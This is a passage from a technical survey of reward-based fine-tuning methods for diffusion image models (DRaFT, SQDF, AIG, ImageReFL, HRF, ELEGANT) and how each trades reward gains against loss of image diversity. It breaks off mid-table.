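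Clark and colleagues measured the gradient's growth and tested whether it explained why DRaFT-50 performed worse than DRaFT-1 by capping the gradient's length at values from 0.001 to 1,000. A tight cap helped DRaFT-50 considerably and a loose one impeded its training, while DRaFT-1 performed almost identically under every cap. DRaFT-50 didn't catch up even with a tight cap, so exploding gradients explain only part of the gap.

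DRaFT-1 can change more than the finishing details of a picture, even though its gradient covers only the final step, when the layout is already settled. All 50 steps use the same weights, so a change learned from the last step also affects the earlier ones. The effect probably carries over because the network has much the same task at every t, which is to estimate the finished image from a blend of image and noise. A weight change that makes this estimate more vivid at the last step will usually make it more vivid earlier too, and the sampler then heads for a different picture from the start.

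In two experiments, Clark and colleagues applied the LoRA weights during only some of the sampling steps. In the first, they used the base model for the early steps and switched the LoRA weights on for the rest. The images changed substantially only when the weights were active for at least the last 10 to 20 steps. In the second, they switched the weights on at the start and off partway through, and found that the early steps mattered as well.

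The angle between the DRaFT-1 gradient and the DRaFT-K gradient approaches 90 degrees once K exceeds 30, so DRaFT-1 follows a different rule rather than a lower-compute approximation to full DRaFT. This rule happens to raise the reward faster, but no theorem establishes where it ends up.

### Fast gains, then the same picture

The first experiment used the 45 animal prompts and the aesthetic score from the DDPO paper. A run made 2,000 updates of four images each and took about an hour and a half on four Google TPUv4 chips. DDPO reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 scored images. Black and colleagues supplied this figure from a new run because their original code for the aesthetic reward had a bug. Clark and colleagues state that DRaFT maximises the score more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

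The images improved at first, but all the gradient methods later collapsed to very similar high-scoring images. As the three-kind example showed, even an accurate reward has a single image as its optimum when there is no penalty, and DRaFT's speed gets the model there sooner. Clark and colleagues instead blame the reward and call the collapse reward hacking.

The DRaFT paper tried to fix the collapse by changing the reward in two ways. One was dropout, which randomly disables parts of the aesthetic network during training so that the generator can't rely on any particular part. The collapse occurred even with 95% of the units disabled. The other was a bonus for dissimilarity between images in the same batch, which increased variety within the batch but lowered the aesthetic score and made the pictures overly stylised. The bonus may also have had the wrong target. In a batch of four drawn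 from 45 prompts, most pairs show different animals, so the bonus mainly rewarded differences between animals and did little to make images of the same animal more varied.

The larger experiment trained on HPSv2 with its own set of prompts, for 10,000 updates of 16 images each. The scores below are averages over four categories of test prompts.

| Model | HPSv2 |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (base model) | 0.2695 |
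| DRaFT-50 | 0.3033 |
| DRaFT-30 | 0.3116 |
| DRaFT-10 | 0.3431 |
| DRaFT-5 | 0.3500 |
| DRaFT-1 | 0.3467 |
| ReFL | 0.3427 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.3536 |

Full DRaFT gained less than half as much as DRaFT-1. K = 5 scored slightly higher than K = 1, although Clark and colleagues say smaller K is better. Their preference for K = 1 is easier to defend on compute, since each extra step needs another backward pass through the network.

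The DRaFT paper tested whether the gains carried over to another reward by training on PickScore and measuring HPSv2. DRaFT-1 reached 0.2875 and DRaFT-LV 0.2870. Both beat the base model, but they gained only a fifth to a quarter as much as training on HPSv2 itself produced. Even this may overstate how well the gains carry over, because PickScore and HPSv2 are fine-tuned versions of the same CLIP model and probably share some of its blind spots. Changing the training prompts lowered the score much less. DRaFT-LV still scored 0.3349 when trained on HPSv2 with a different set of prompts.

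Training on HPSv2 made the pictures more colourful and less photographic. A model trained on a mixture of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly almost every time, while the base model did so less than half the time. The same model also filled pictures with detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

### Three restraints, added afterwards

DRaFT's objective has no term involving the base model. Its optimizer applies weight decay, which pulls the network toward the base model by shrinking the LoRA weights slightly at every update, but Clark and colleagues found that this made little difference. They therefore tested three other restraints on DRaFT-LV, training on HPSv2 and using PickScore as the held-out reward.

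Early stopping uses a checkpoint from the middle of the run. The KL term adds β times the squared difference between the noise predictions of the fine-tuned and base models. LoRA scaling leaves training alone and multiplies the LoRA weights by a constant c between 0 and 1 afterwards, so that each weight matrix becomes

W = W_base + c · (LoRA addition)

Setting c = 0 gives the base model, and c = 1 gives the fully fine-tuned one. Scaling by c generalised better from HPSv2 to PickScore than early stopping or the KL term.

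Scaling the LoRA weights by c is also the most convenient of the three methods, because c can be set after a single training run, whereas each value of β requires a new one. Clark and colleagues suggest that users could adjust c for each picture, as they do with the guidance weight. Images changed smoothly as c rose. LoRA weights trained on different rewards could also be added together in chosen proportions to blend their styles without further training. Clark and colleagues used c = 0.75 for the model trained on three rewards. They did not scale the models trained only on HPSv2 or only on PickScore, which they describe as overfit, with less diversity and less photorealism.

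This comparison is a weak test of KL penalties. The penalty covered only the last of the 50 steps. DRaFT's gradient also covered only that step, but the resulting updates change the model's behavior at every step, so the model was free to move away from the base model in the other 49. The penalty also wasn't really a KL divergence, because the formula for one step, |m − m₀|²/(2s²), divides by the variance of the noise that the sampler adds, and a deterministic sampler adds none. Clark and colleagues tested something closer to a velocity anchor on a single step. They judged the results with a second reward model, which scores one image at a time, so the test doesn't show which restraint kept the most variety.

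### What a scaled model samples from

The optimum of a KL-penalized objective is the tilted distribution, even if training falls short of it, but LoRA scaling has no such target distribution. The network's output changes continuously with the scale c, but for c between 0 and 1, nothing bounds the divergence from the base model or guarantees that two images with equal rewards keep their relative frequency. Diversity also may not rise steadily as c falls.

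A one-pixel flow model gives some idea of what to expect. Suppose the base model's pixel values follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the fine-tuned model's follow a much narrower one with standard deviation d. Suppose also that scaling the LoRA weights by c scales the change in velocity by c, which is roughly true for small changes to a network. For a bell curve, the velocity consists of the motion of the centre plus the distance from the centre times the rate at which the curve is stretching or shrinking. Mixing the velocities mixes these rates. Added up over the whole run, the rates give the logarithm of the final spread, so

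log(final spread) = (1 − c) · log 1 + c · log d

and the final spread is d to the power c. If fine-tuning has cut the spread to 0.01, scaling by 0.75 brings it back to only about 0.03, and scaling by a half to 0.1. A user who halves the LoRA weights of a collapsed model gets back a tenth of the variety.

Halving c also has a different effect from halving the reward pressure. If the narrow curve were the tilted distribution for some β, doubling β would widen the spread to only 0.014, while halving c widens it to 0.1. That extra variety may be part of the appeal of scaling. But this example has a single peak. A real model that has entirely stopped making one kind of picture may not start again at an intermediate c, and Clark and colleagues didn't measure whether theirs did.

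### SQDF, a KL penalty at every step

*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines the reward gradient with a proper KL penalty in a method called SQDF. Unlike DRaFT, SQDF uses a noisy sampler, so the KL divergence of each step is well defined.

The program takes a blend xₜ from a store of earlier sampling runs and performs one noisy step, y = m + s · z, where m is the step's mean, s the noise level and z a random draw. A second network then predicts the finished image from y in a single step, and the reward model scores the prediction. The loss for this step is

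−γⁿ · r(prediction from y) + β · |m − m₀|² / (2s²)

where m₀ is the base model's mean and n is the number of sampling steps still to come. The gradient travels from the score through the prediction to y, and from y to m, so it never passes through a chain of sampling steps.

In theory, the first term should be the soft Q-function, β · log(average of exp(r/β)), where the average runs over all the images that the base model might still make from y. Kang and colleagues replace it with the reward of one predicted image, which is a crude substitute early in sampling, when many pictures are still possible. To reduce the error, they predict the image with a consistency model, trained to jump from any blend to a finished image, which it does much better than the usual one-step guess. They also shrink the reward term at early steps with a discount γ, set to 0.9 for the aesthetic score. At the first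 of 50 steps the factor is 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.006, while the KL penalty keeps its full weight. Relative to the reward, the penalty is therefore about 170 times as heavy at the start of sampling as at the end. This should keep the early steps, where the layout forms, especially close to the base model.

Kang and colleagues also separate two failures that the DRaFT paper had treated as one. The first is semantic collapse, where the pictures stop matching the prompt. They detect it with ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore. The second is diversity collapse, where the pictures become too alike. They measure it with DreamSim and with LPIPS, an older network-based distance between images. Both happened when they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic score with DRaFT-1. The animals dissolved into abstract textures, and the textures became more alike. DDPO, which doesn't use reward gradients,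 reached lower aesthetic scores and still lost diversity quickly, so exploitable reward gradients can't be the only cause of diversity collapse.

They then tested whether adding a KL term to the older methods would match SQDF. They trained DRaFT, DDPO and SQDF with three penalty weights each and plotted the aesthetic score against the other measures. SQDF mostly had the best combinations of reward, prompt match and diversity. DRaFT's weights ran from 0.03 to 0.04 and SQDF's from 2 to 4. These ranges are closer than they look, because DRaFT's penalty adds up 50 steps while SQDF's loss covers one at a time, and 50 · 0.04 = 2. But DRaFT's range is narrow, so it covers only a short piece of the method's curve. SQDF also differs from penalised DRaFT in its sampler, discount, consistency model and store of old samples, so the comparison shows that SQDF works better as a whole but not which part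 is responsible.

Removing the parts one at a time doesn't settle this. Without the consistency model, the aesthetic score fell from 7.87 to 7.10 and DreamSim diversity rose from 0.58 to 0.62. Without the store of old samples, the score rose to 8.06 and diversity fell to 0.56. Each removal improved one number and worsened the other, which could simply be movement along the same reward-diversity curve.

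The results on SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, are easier to interpret. The DRaFT model in this comparison is DRaFT-1 without a penalty.

| SDXL trained on the aesthetic score | Aesthetic | ImageReward | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.45 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| DRaFT-1 | 7.18 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| SQDF | 7.86 | 1.21 | 0.57 |

SQDF is ahead on all three measures, so no choice of stopping point is needed to rank these two models. It still lost about a fifth of the base model's diversity, against a third for DRaFT. The DRaFT row also shows why it helps to measure the two collapses separately. ImageReward went up slightly, so there was no semantic collapse to see, yet the images had become much more alike. (The diversity figures average over all pairs of generated images, apparently including pairs from different prompts, so they may understate how similar the images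 for a single prompt had become.)

Another of their experiments shows that a KL penalty doesn't prevent semantic collapse by itself. The methods could query the aesthetic score only 15,360 times and had to learn a substitute reward from the scores they received. One version of SEIKO, an earlier method that also combines a KL penalty with backpropagation through the sampler, reached an aesthetic score of 7.80 but an ImageReward of −1.69. The matching version of SQDF reached 7.87 with an ImageReward of 1.14. Kang and colleagues ran SEIKO with its published settings, and a heavier penalty might have narrowed the gap.

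### Hacking as an adversarial attack

DRaFT follows the reward model's gradient just as an adversarial attack on an image classifier follows the classifier's gradient to find a small change to the pixels that flips its answer. Clark and colleagues made the resemblance explicit in one demonstration by rewarding the generator when a classifier mistook its mice for cats. The resulting animals kept the shape of a mouse but acquired the texture of a cat.

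Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, treat reward hacking as this kind of attack. They argue that a reward model is least trustworthy where its score is sharp, meaning that a tiny change to the image moves it a lot. Their measure of sharpness is the drop in score after a small step of length ρ in the worst direction:

sharpness = average of r(x) − r( x − ρ · g/|g| )

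where g is now the gradient of the score with respect to the image x. While training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT-K, they found that sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. Since all of these quantities shift as training goes on, the correlation alone doesn't prove that sharpness causes the decline.

Their remedy, RSA-FT, gives a more direct test. At each update, the program moves the image a short way in the direction that lowers the reward most and computes the training gradient there. It also temporarily shifts the generator's weights in the direction that lowers the reward before it computes the update. A narrow spike in the reward then offers little benefit, because the score a short distance away is low. The reward model doesn't need retraining.

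Adding RSA-FT to DRaFT-LV raised HPSv2.1, a newer version of the training reward, from 26.87 to 28.28 on the HPSv2 test prompts. PickScore rose from 20.67 to 20.91 and ImageReward from 0.126 to 0.191. On DrawBench prompts, plain DRaFT-LV had lowered PickScore slightly, from the base model's 21.02 to 20.96, and RSA-FT raised it to 21.12. Both the trained and held-out rewards rose, whereas most restraints sacrifice some of the trained reward to protect the held-out ones. This suggests that the sharp directions were slowing training as well as misdirecting it.

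These numbers come from a mild DRaFT run, though, in which Kim and Sim used a tenth of the learning rate that Clark and colleagues had used for HPSv2. On the test prompts, their ReFL run reached 34.95 and DRaFT-LV reached 26.87, whereas DRaFT-LV was slightly ahead in the original comparison. So these results don't show whether flattening the reward would help a model that is close to collapse. Seventeen people also compared images from two larger generators, fine-tuned using ReFL and another gradient method, with and without RSA-FT. They preferred the RSA-FT images for visual quality in 57% to 65% of comparisons, but Kim and Sim say the study is too small to be conclusive.

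The main results include no measure of diversity, and there is little reason to expect it to improve. A flattened reward still has a highest point, so without a penalty the optimum is still a single picture.

### Post-training in Kandinsky 5.0

Developers have since used truncated reward gradients to train released models. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), the technical report on a family of open image and video generators from Kandinsky Lab, describes an image model with 6 billion parameters. After pretraining, the developers fine-tuned it on a small set of selected high-quality pictures, then trained it on a reward using DRaFT-K with K = 10. The reward compares each generated image with a real picture from the selected set. The objective also includes a KL term, with a weight of 0.02, that keeps the model close to a frozen copy from before the reward stage.

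The developers thus chose to apply a penalty during training rather than scale the weights afterwards. *Kandinsky 5.0* shows the effect of the reward stage in sample pictures for three prompts. Human raters also compared the finished model with FLUX.1 [dev] and Qwen-Image on visual quality and prompt following. Neither criterion measures variety, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward stage from that of the fine-tuning before it.

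## Annealed Importance Guidance, which mixes the base model back in at sampling time

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that maximising the average reward leads to a single image even if the reward model is flawless. Clark and colleagues had instead blamed flaws in the reward model for DRaFT's near-identical pictures. Jena and colleagues' remedy, Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), leaves training unchanged. It runs the base model and the fine-tuned model together during sampling and blends their outputs, shifting the weight from the base model to the fine-tuned model as the picture forms.

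### Why pure reward maximisation ends in one image

For a given prompt, let R be the highest reward that any image can get. A generator that makes image x with probability p(x) falls short of R by

R − average reward = sum over all x of p(x) · ( R − r(x) )

The shortfall has no negative terms, so it is zero only if the generator never makes an image that scores below R. If only one image scores R, the best generator makes that image every time. Jena and colleagues obtain the same result with a Lagrange multiplier.

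The argument assumes that some image reaches the highest reward, a safe assumption because pixel values are bounded and reward networks are normally continuous. It also assumes that the generator can produce any distribution. A real network can't, and LoRA restricts it further, but Jena and colleagues still saw severe collapse in LoRA models trained with DRaFT.

The assumption of a unique best image is more doubtful. The proof allows a few images to tie for the highest reward, but not many. This is reasonable for PickScore and HPSv2, whose scores rarely tie, but not for GenEval or text-rendering accuracy, where every correct picture can get full marks. A generator that makes a thousand different correct pictures then scores as well as one that repeats a single correct picture, so the proof doesn't predict collapse.

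Jena and colleagues' proof also requires the objective to contain only the reward. It therefore doesn't apply to direct preference optimization (DPO), although they say it makes no assumption about the fine-tuning algorithm and list DPO among the examples. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse images without a separate reward model, but its loss comes from the KL-penalised objective, whose optimum is the tilted distribution.

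*Beyond the Dirac Delta* derives the collapse from the tilted distribution instead. If x* is the image with the highest reward, then

q(x) / q(x*) = b(x) / b(x*) · exp( (r(x) − r(x*)) / β )

As β approaches zero, the exponential also approaches zero for every image that scores below x*, so x* takes all the probability. This holds only if the base model can generate x*. When images tie, even a tiny penalty keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the base model, which could otherwise drift.

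The same reasoning explains why reward dropout failed in the DRaFT paper. Each random set u of disabled units gives a slightly different reward r_u. Because u doesn't depend on the image, one can average over u first:

average over x and u of r_u(x) = average over x of r̃(x), where r̃(x) = average over u of r_u(x)

The averaged reward r̃ is a fixed function of the image with its own maximum, so the generator collapses onto that maximum instead. This reasoning is sound and also applies to an average of several reward models. Dropout may still help against reward hacking, because an image that exploits a few units may score lower when those units are often off.

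### The blend and its schedule

AIG borrows its form from annealed importance sampling, a statistical method that moves samples from an easy distribution to a difficult one through a series of intermediate distributions. Jena and colleagues use the base model as the easy distribution and the fine-tuned model as the difficult one. The intermediate distribution at time t is proportional to

(base density)^(1 − tᵖ) · (fine-tuned density)^(tᵖ)

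The sampler needs the gradient of the log density, and the logarithm turns the exponents into weights. For a given blend and time, each model's velocity is the same linear function of its gradient, so the velocities mix with the same weights:

v = (1 − tᵖ) · v_base + tᵖ · v_tuned

The user chooses the exponent p. Halfway through sampling, the fine-tuned model has half the weight at p = 1, a quarter at p = 2, and 3% at p = 5.

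The position of the blend matters because the sampler determines different features at different times. Suppose the training pictures form two groups, centred at −1 and 1. At t = 0.1, the centres of the blended groups are only 0.2 apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.9, so a blend could still end up in either group. At t = 0.9, the centres are 1.8 apart and the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the group is already determined. Jena and colleagues simulated a similar case by restarting a noisy sampler from single blends. Restarts from early blends reached both groups, while restarts from late ones only made small adjustments within a group. In a picture, the early steps determine something like the pose or layout, and the late steps adjust texture and fine detail.

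Jena and colleagues object that KL penalties and LoRA scaling constrain every denoising step equally. Constraining the late steps also pulls the image back toward the base model's style, which the reward was supposed to change. AIG uses the base model to set the layout in the early steps, then shifts to the fine-tuned model for the style and fine detail.

In the theory behind the blend, the fine-tuned model has all the weight at t = 1, so the last distribution in the series is the fine-tuned model's collapsed one. A sampler that followed the series exactly would therefore end with no more variety than the fine-tuned model. AIG keeps variety because its sampler follows the series only approximately and usually finishes a picture near where the base model left it.

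Even using the base model for the early steps would fail if the fine-tuned model had collapsed completely. A perfect model of a single image x* has the velocity (x* − x)/(1 − t), which leads from any blend to x* by t = 1. AIG therefore needs a fine-tuned network that can still complete layouts it would no longer produce on its own. DRaFT's networks apparently can, presumably because they were trained only on blends from their own sampling runs, so their outputs for other blends stayed closer to the base model's.

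### AIG against KL penalties and LoRA scaling

Jena and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL on PickScore and on HPSv2, using DRaFT-1 with 25 sampling steps. They compared seven values of p with eight KL penalty weights and a range of LoRA scales. To measure diversity, they made 50 images for each of 40 prompts and compared them with the base model's images. Besides FID, they used recall, the share of the base model's images that have close counterparts among the fine-tuned model's. They also introduced a spectral distance, which compares how widely the two sets of images spread in feature space:

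spectral distance = Σᵢ ( eᵢ − e′ᵢ )²

Here e and e′ are the variances of each set along its own main axes, in order of size. If every picture shifts by the same amount in feature space, FID rises but the spectral distance stays at zero.

With PickScore, AIG had the best trade-off between reward and diversity on every measure. LoRA scaling was competitive on FID but had lower recall and a larger spectral distance, especially on SDXL. With HPSv2, AIG's lead was smaller, and the KL penalty overtook LoRA scaling. Jena and colleagues published these trade-offs as curves, without a table of values.

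The KL comparison has the same weakness as the one in the DRaFT paper. The penalty's gradient covered only the last sampling step, where the AIG paper itself argues the base model should have the least influence. Stable Diffusion 1.4 also broke down at a penalty weight of 10, which worked for SDXL. This suggests unstable training, since a heavier penalty should keep a model closer to the base model. The curves therefore don't show that AIG beats a penalty on the whole sampling run, such as SQDF's, which is strongest in the early steps.

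Thirty-six people then compared sets of nine images from AIG, at p = 2, with sets of nine from plain DRaFT, casting more than 1,500 votes. They preferred AIG for diversity and quality, and rated it no worse at matching the prompt. The study didn't include LoRA scaling, the alternative to AIG that takes the least compute.

AIG's main drawback is the extra computing time. A 25-step run needs about 50 network evaluations instead of 25, and guidance doubles both numbers. With LoRA, the second model takes little extra memory. The user can try a new p without training, whereas training with each KL penalty weight took 32 hours of H100 GPU time.

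AIG is also limited by its assumption that every kind of picture the base model makes has a high-scoring version nearby, as Jena and colleagues note. The assumption usually holds for style but may fail for content. If the base model has laid out three wolves and the prompt asked for four, the late steps can improve the fur but probably can't add a wolf. Consistent with this, AIG only slightly improved how well pictures matched their prompts.

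### ImageReFL: switching models partway

In *ImageReFL*, Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025) replace the gradual blend with a switch. The base model handles the first steps, and the fine-tuned model handles the rest. Only one network runs at each step, but both sets of weights must be available, which they call the method's primary limitation.

They first tried the switch on models trained with ReFL, which scores one-step guesses from late in the run. It gave good pictures only if the fine-tuned model ran for at least half of the 40 steps. In their view, a ReFL model makes its improvements early, even though the training gradient covers only one late step, so it never learns to change much near the end.

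ImageReFL trains the model to make changes late in sampling. It adds noise to a real photograph up to an intermediate time, lets the model finish the picture, scores the result, and computes the gradient through the final step. The ordinary denoising loss keeps the model stable, and every fourth update is a normal ReFL update from pure noise. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ten steps with the resulting model matched or beat thirty steps with the ReFL model.

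The table gives results for training on HPSv2.1. DINO diversity is the average distance between images for the same prompt, measured using the features of DINO, an image network. FID here compares the images with real photographs.

| Base model and method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | DINO diversity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, ReFL | 37.80 | 22.07 | 1.163 | 0.172 | 48.4 |
| SD 1.5, ReFL with AIG | 36.07 | 21.89 | 1.024 | 0.231 | 42.5 |
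| SD 1.5, ReFL with a switch | 36.83 | 22.00 | 1.070 | 0.220 | 39.8 |
| SD 1.5, ImageReFL | 37.00 | 22.05 | 1.178 | 0.220 | 39.9 |
| SDXL, ReFL | 39.31 | 22.96 | 1.475 | 0.153 | 45.3 |
| SDXL, ReFL with AIG | 37.48 | 23.00 | 1.295 | 0.233 | 42.2 |
| SDXL, ReFL with a switch | 37.02 | 23.25 | 1.445 | 0.232 | 29.0 |
| SDXL, ImageReFL | 37.00 | 23.54 | 1.519 | 0.212 | 31.7 |

On SDXL, AIG and the plain switch have almost the same diversity. AIG scores slightly higher on the trained reward, but the switch scores higher on both held-out rewards and has a much lower FID. A smooth schedule is therefore not clearly better than a switch, although these AIG results use ReFL models and a single setting, which Sorokin and colleagues chose to match ImageReFL's diversity. Most of the recovered diversity comes from the switch itself, while the extra training mainly raises the scores and, on SDXL, gives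 back some diversity.

Twenty people compared ImageReFL with plain ReFL. ImageReFL won on diversity in 69% to 77% of comparisons. It also won on visual appeal in three of the four set-ups, but in the fourth, Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on HPSv2.1, it won only 46% of comparisons.

### Hierarchical fine-tuning: the same premise in training

Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024), in *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, apply the early-late distinction to training, so that sampling needs only one network. They first tried the switch in reverse, starting with a DDPO model and changing to the base model partway. Even switching at the midpoint produced nearly the same pictures as using the DDPO model throughout, so DDPO had made most of its changes in the early steps.

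Hierarchical Reward Fine-tuning (HRF) starts from a finished image and adds noise up to an intermediate step. The model completes the picture several times, and DDPO updates the model using only the denoising steps in those completions. The starting points come from three windows, such as steps 8–12, 18–22 and 28–32 of 40. A variant, HRF-D, picks the starting step automatically, favouring steps where the reward improves most and the picture changes least.

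Barceló and colleagues tested both on a small diffusion model that generates faces without prompts. They measured diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a set effectively contains.

| Model | Aesthetic score | Vendi score | JPEG size (large is rewarded) | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.11 | 10.34 | 17.26 | 10.34 |
| DDPO | 5.55 | 4.55 | 21.59 | 8.63 |
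| HRF | 5.18 | 9.89 | 23.81 | 9.84 |
| HRF-D | 5.41 | 9.59 | 38.77 | 10.30 |

On the aesthetic score, HRF kept nearly all the diversity but made only about a sixth of DDPO's gain, so it may have kept the diversity because it changed the base model less. HRF-D made two thirds of DDPO's gain and still kept most of the diversity, but there is no DDPO checkpoint at the same reward to compare it with. The file-size results are stronger evidence, because both versions beat DDPO on both reward and diversity. But a reward for large JPEG files can be raised by fine noise, which late steps can add to any face. These results therefore don't show how HRF would do on a reward that requires a different layout.

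### Hand-tuned rules and a collapsed model

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* argues that sampling-time methods such as AIG and the switch rely on hand-tuned rules and don't address collapse during training. Its method, DRIFT, adds incentives for diversity to the training.

The first complaint is accurate. Sorokin and colleagues used the ReFL model for 30 of the 40 steps on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but 20 on SDXL, and there is no theory for choosing where to switch. The best place probably depends on the reward as well, since in HRF later starting points worked better for the aesthetic score and earlier ones for file size. But a KL penalty weight also needs tuning, which takes a training run for each value, and DRIFT also has weights and noise levels set by hand.

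The second complaint is more serious because reinforcement learning can only learn from images that the model still makes. If a model stops making a kind of picture early in training, it can't learn to make an excellent version later, and mixing in the base model at sampling time won't supply one. Anyone who receives only the fine-tuned weights also gets the collapsed model. But for users who have both models, the variety of the final pictures matters more than whether the fine-tuned model has collapsed.

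The experiments in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* include one sampling-time method, CADS, which adds noise to the prompt's vectors. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore, CADS had higher DreamSim diversity than the base model (0.78 against 0.75) but a lower reward (0.23 against 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 1), while DRIFT had a diversity of 0.57 and a reward of 0.92. CADS doesn't blend a reward-trained model with its base model, so these results provide little evidence about AIG or ImageReFL and don't settle the dispute. The two approaches can also be combined, since a user could apply AIG to a model trained with DRIFT, which would have more variety left for the late steps to use.

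## Why a KL penalty on the sampling path misses its target, and the noise schedule that corrects it

DPOK and SQDF penalise the path KL because nobody can compute the divergence between two models' finished images. Even with unlimited training, this penalty usually doesn't lead to the tilted distribution, because the starting noise influences the image and fine-tuning can't change how often each starting noise comes up. To correct this, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*, also train the distribution of the starting noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues (2024) instead make the sampler so noisy at the start that the finished image doesn't depend on the starting noise.

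### Fine-tuning as steering

Write a(x, t) for the drift of the base model's noisy sampler, which is everything that multiplies dt in its SDE. Fine-tuning adds a steering term u:

dx = ( a(x, t) + σ(t) · u(x, t) ) dt + σ(t) dB

Choosing the best u is a problem in stochastic optimal control, the theory of how to steer a random process at the lowest cost. In a step of length h, steering moves the mean of the next blend by h · σ · u, while the sampler adds noise with standard deviation σ · √h. With these values, DPOK's penalty for one step, |m − m₀|²/(2s²), becomes h · |u|²/2. Adding up the steps and letting h shrink gives

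path KL from a given starting noise = average of ½ ∫ |u|² dt, with t running from 0 to 1

The objective is the average reward minus β times this quantity. From here on, r stands for the reward divided by β, so the penalty has a weight of 1.

The best steering also has a formula. At a blend x and time t, it is

u = σ(t) · ∇ log( average of exp(r) over the images the base model would still make from x )

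It therefore pushes the blend toward places from which the base model is more likely to reach a high reward. Uehara and colleagues warn against simply adding the gradient of r(x) at every step. The reward model scores finished images, and its gradient at a half-finished blend isn't the gradient of this average.

### The factor that depends on the starting noise

For a fixed starting noise x₀, the argument that gave the tilted distribution applies to whole paths instead of images. The best distribution over paths from x₀ is the base model's, reweighted by exp(r) and divided by whatever makes it add up to one:

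Z(x₀) = average of exp(r) over the images the base model makes from x₀

Let V(x₀) = −log Z(x₀). Since the starting noise keeps its original distribution, the optimum over all paths is

p(path) = b(path) · exp( r(x₁) + V(x₀) )

where x₁ is the finished image. In control theory, V is the value function, here the lowest total of penalty minus reward that steering can achieve from x₀. The tilted distribution has a single constant in place of V(x₀), the same for every path.

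Averaging over the starting noises that could have led to x₁ gives the distribution of finished images:

p(x₁) = b(x₁) · exp(r(x₁)) · average of 1/Z(x₀) over those starting noises

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call the resulting error the initial value function bias. The last factor makes images rarer if they tend to come from favourable starting noises, where Z is large, so two images with equal rewards don't keep the relative frequency they had in the base model. *WTF?!* (2026), a paper on a different fine-tuning method, derives the same factor and concludes that the final distribution is generally not the tilted one.

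The path KL also penalises changes in the routes to each image, so the fine-tuned model could reach the tilted distribution without extra penalty only by keeping the base model's routes to each image, including the same mix of starting noises. It would then have to start more often from noises that tend to lead to high-reward images, but the sampler draws every noise as often as before. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues point out that large language models don't have this problem, because their text doesn't depend on a starting noise.

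### A worked example with two starting noises

Suppose there are only two starting noises, A and B, and the sampler draws each half the time. From A, the base model makes a good image with probability 0.1, and from B with probability 0.9. Half of its images are good overall. Let exp(r) be 4 for a good image and 1 for a bad one. The tilted distribution then makes good images with probability

0.5 · 4 / (0.5 · 4 + 0.5 · 1) = 0.80

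The path penalty reweights the images from each starting noise separately. From A, the reweighted values are 0.1 · 4 = 0.4 for good images and 0.9 for bad ones, so Z = 1.3 and good images make up 0.4/1.3, or 31%. From B, the values are 3.6 and 0.1, so Z = 3.7 and good images make up 97%. The average is 64%, well short of the 80% target.

More training wouldn't close the gap. With B at 97%, the model could reach 80% overall only by raising A from 10% to about 63%. That would add 0.73 to the reward from A but 0.82 to the divergence, which is worse than leaving A at 10%.

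With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise fixes the image. Suppose A always leads to a bad image and B to a good one. Then Z(x₀) is simply exp(r) for the one image that x₀ produces, r + V is zero, and the optimum is the unchanged base model, with 50% good images. Any change to the velocity would send a path somewhere the base model never goes, at an infinite divergence. (The squared-difference penalty that Clark and colleagues tried with a deterministic sampler doesn't have this effect, because it isn't a path KL.)

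| Method | Share of runs starting at A | Good images from A | Good images from B | Good images overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Path penalty, deterministic sampler | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Path penalty, noisy sampler | 50% | 31% | 97% | 64% |
| Path penalty with trained starting noise | 26% | 31% | 97% | 80% |
| Path penalty, memoryless sampler | 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

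The last two rows are the remedies.

### Training the starting noise as well

Uehara and colleagues also let the distribution of starting noise change, and add its divergence from the original distribution to the penalty. At the optimum, the density of each starting noise x₀ is its original density times Z(x₀), divided by a constant. In the example, A and B get weights of 0.5 · 1.3 = 0.65 and 0.5 · 3.7 = 1.85, so the sampler starts at A 26% of the time and at B 74%. The share of good images is then 0.26 · 0.31 + 0.74 · 0.97 ≈ 80%, as in the tilted distribution. For each finished image, the sampling paths that lead to it have the same distribution as in the base model.

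*Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control* (2024) treats this result rigorously and extends the analysis to f-divergences, a family of distances between distributions that includes the KL divergence.

The method, called ELEGANT, has three stages:

1. The program makes images with the base model and trains a network to predict the final reward from the starting noise. This estimates log Z(x₀) up to a constant.
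2. It trains a second noisy process that starts from a fixed point and produces starting noise with the new distribution.
3. It trains the steering term from that noise, with the path penalty.

To sample an image, the user runs the second process and then the steered generator.

In the first stage, Uehara and colleagues predict the average of r instead of the average of exp(r), because estimating the latter directly is numerically unstable when β is small. The two are equivalent only if the reward varies around its average in the same way for every starting noise. That condition fails in the two-noise example, but the approximation would still give 81% good images, so the error can be small.

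Uehara and colleagues tested ELEGANT on a task where they knew the true reward, so they could measure reward hacking directly. The samples were eight-letter DNA sequences, and the reward was how strongly each sequence binds to a human protein. Each method fine-tuned the model on a network's estimate of that reward.

| Method | Estimated reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
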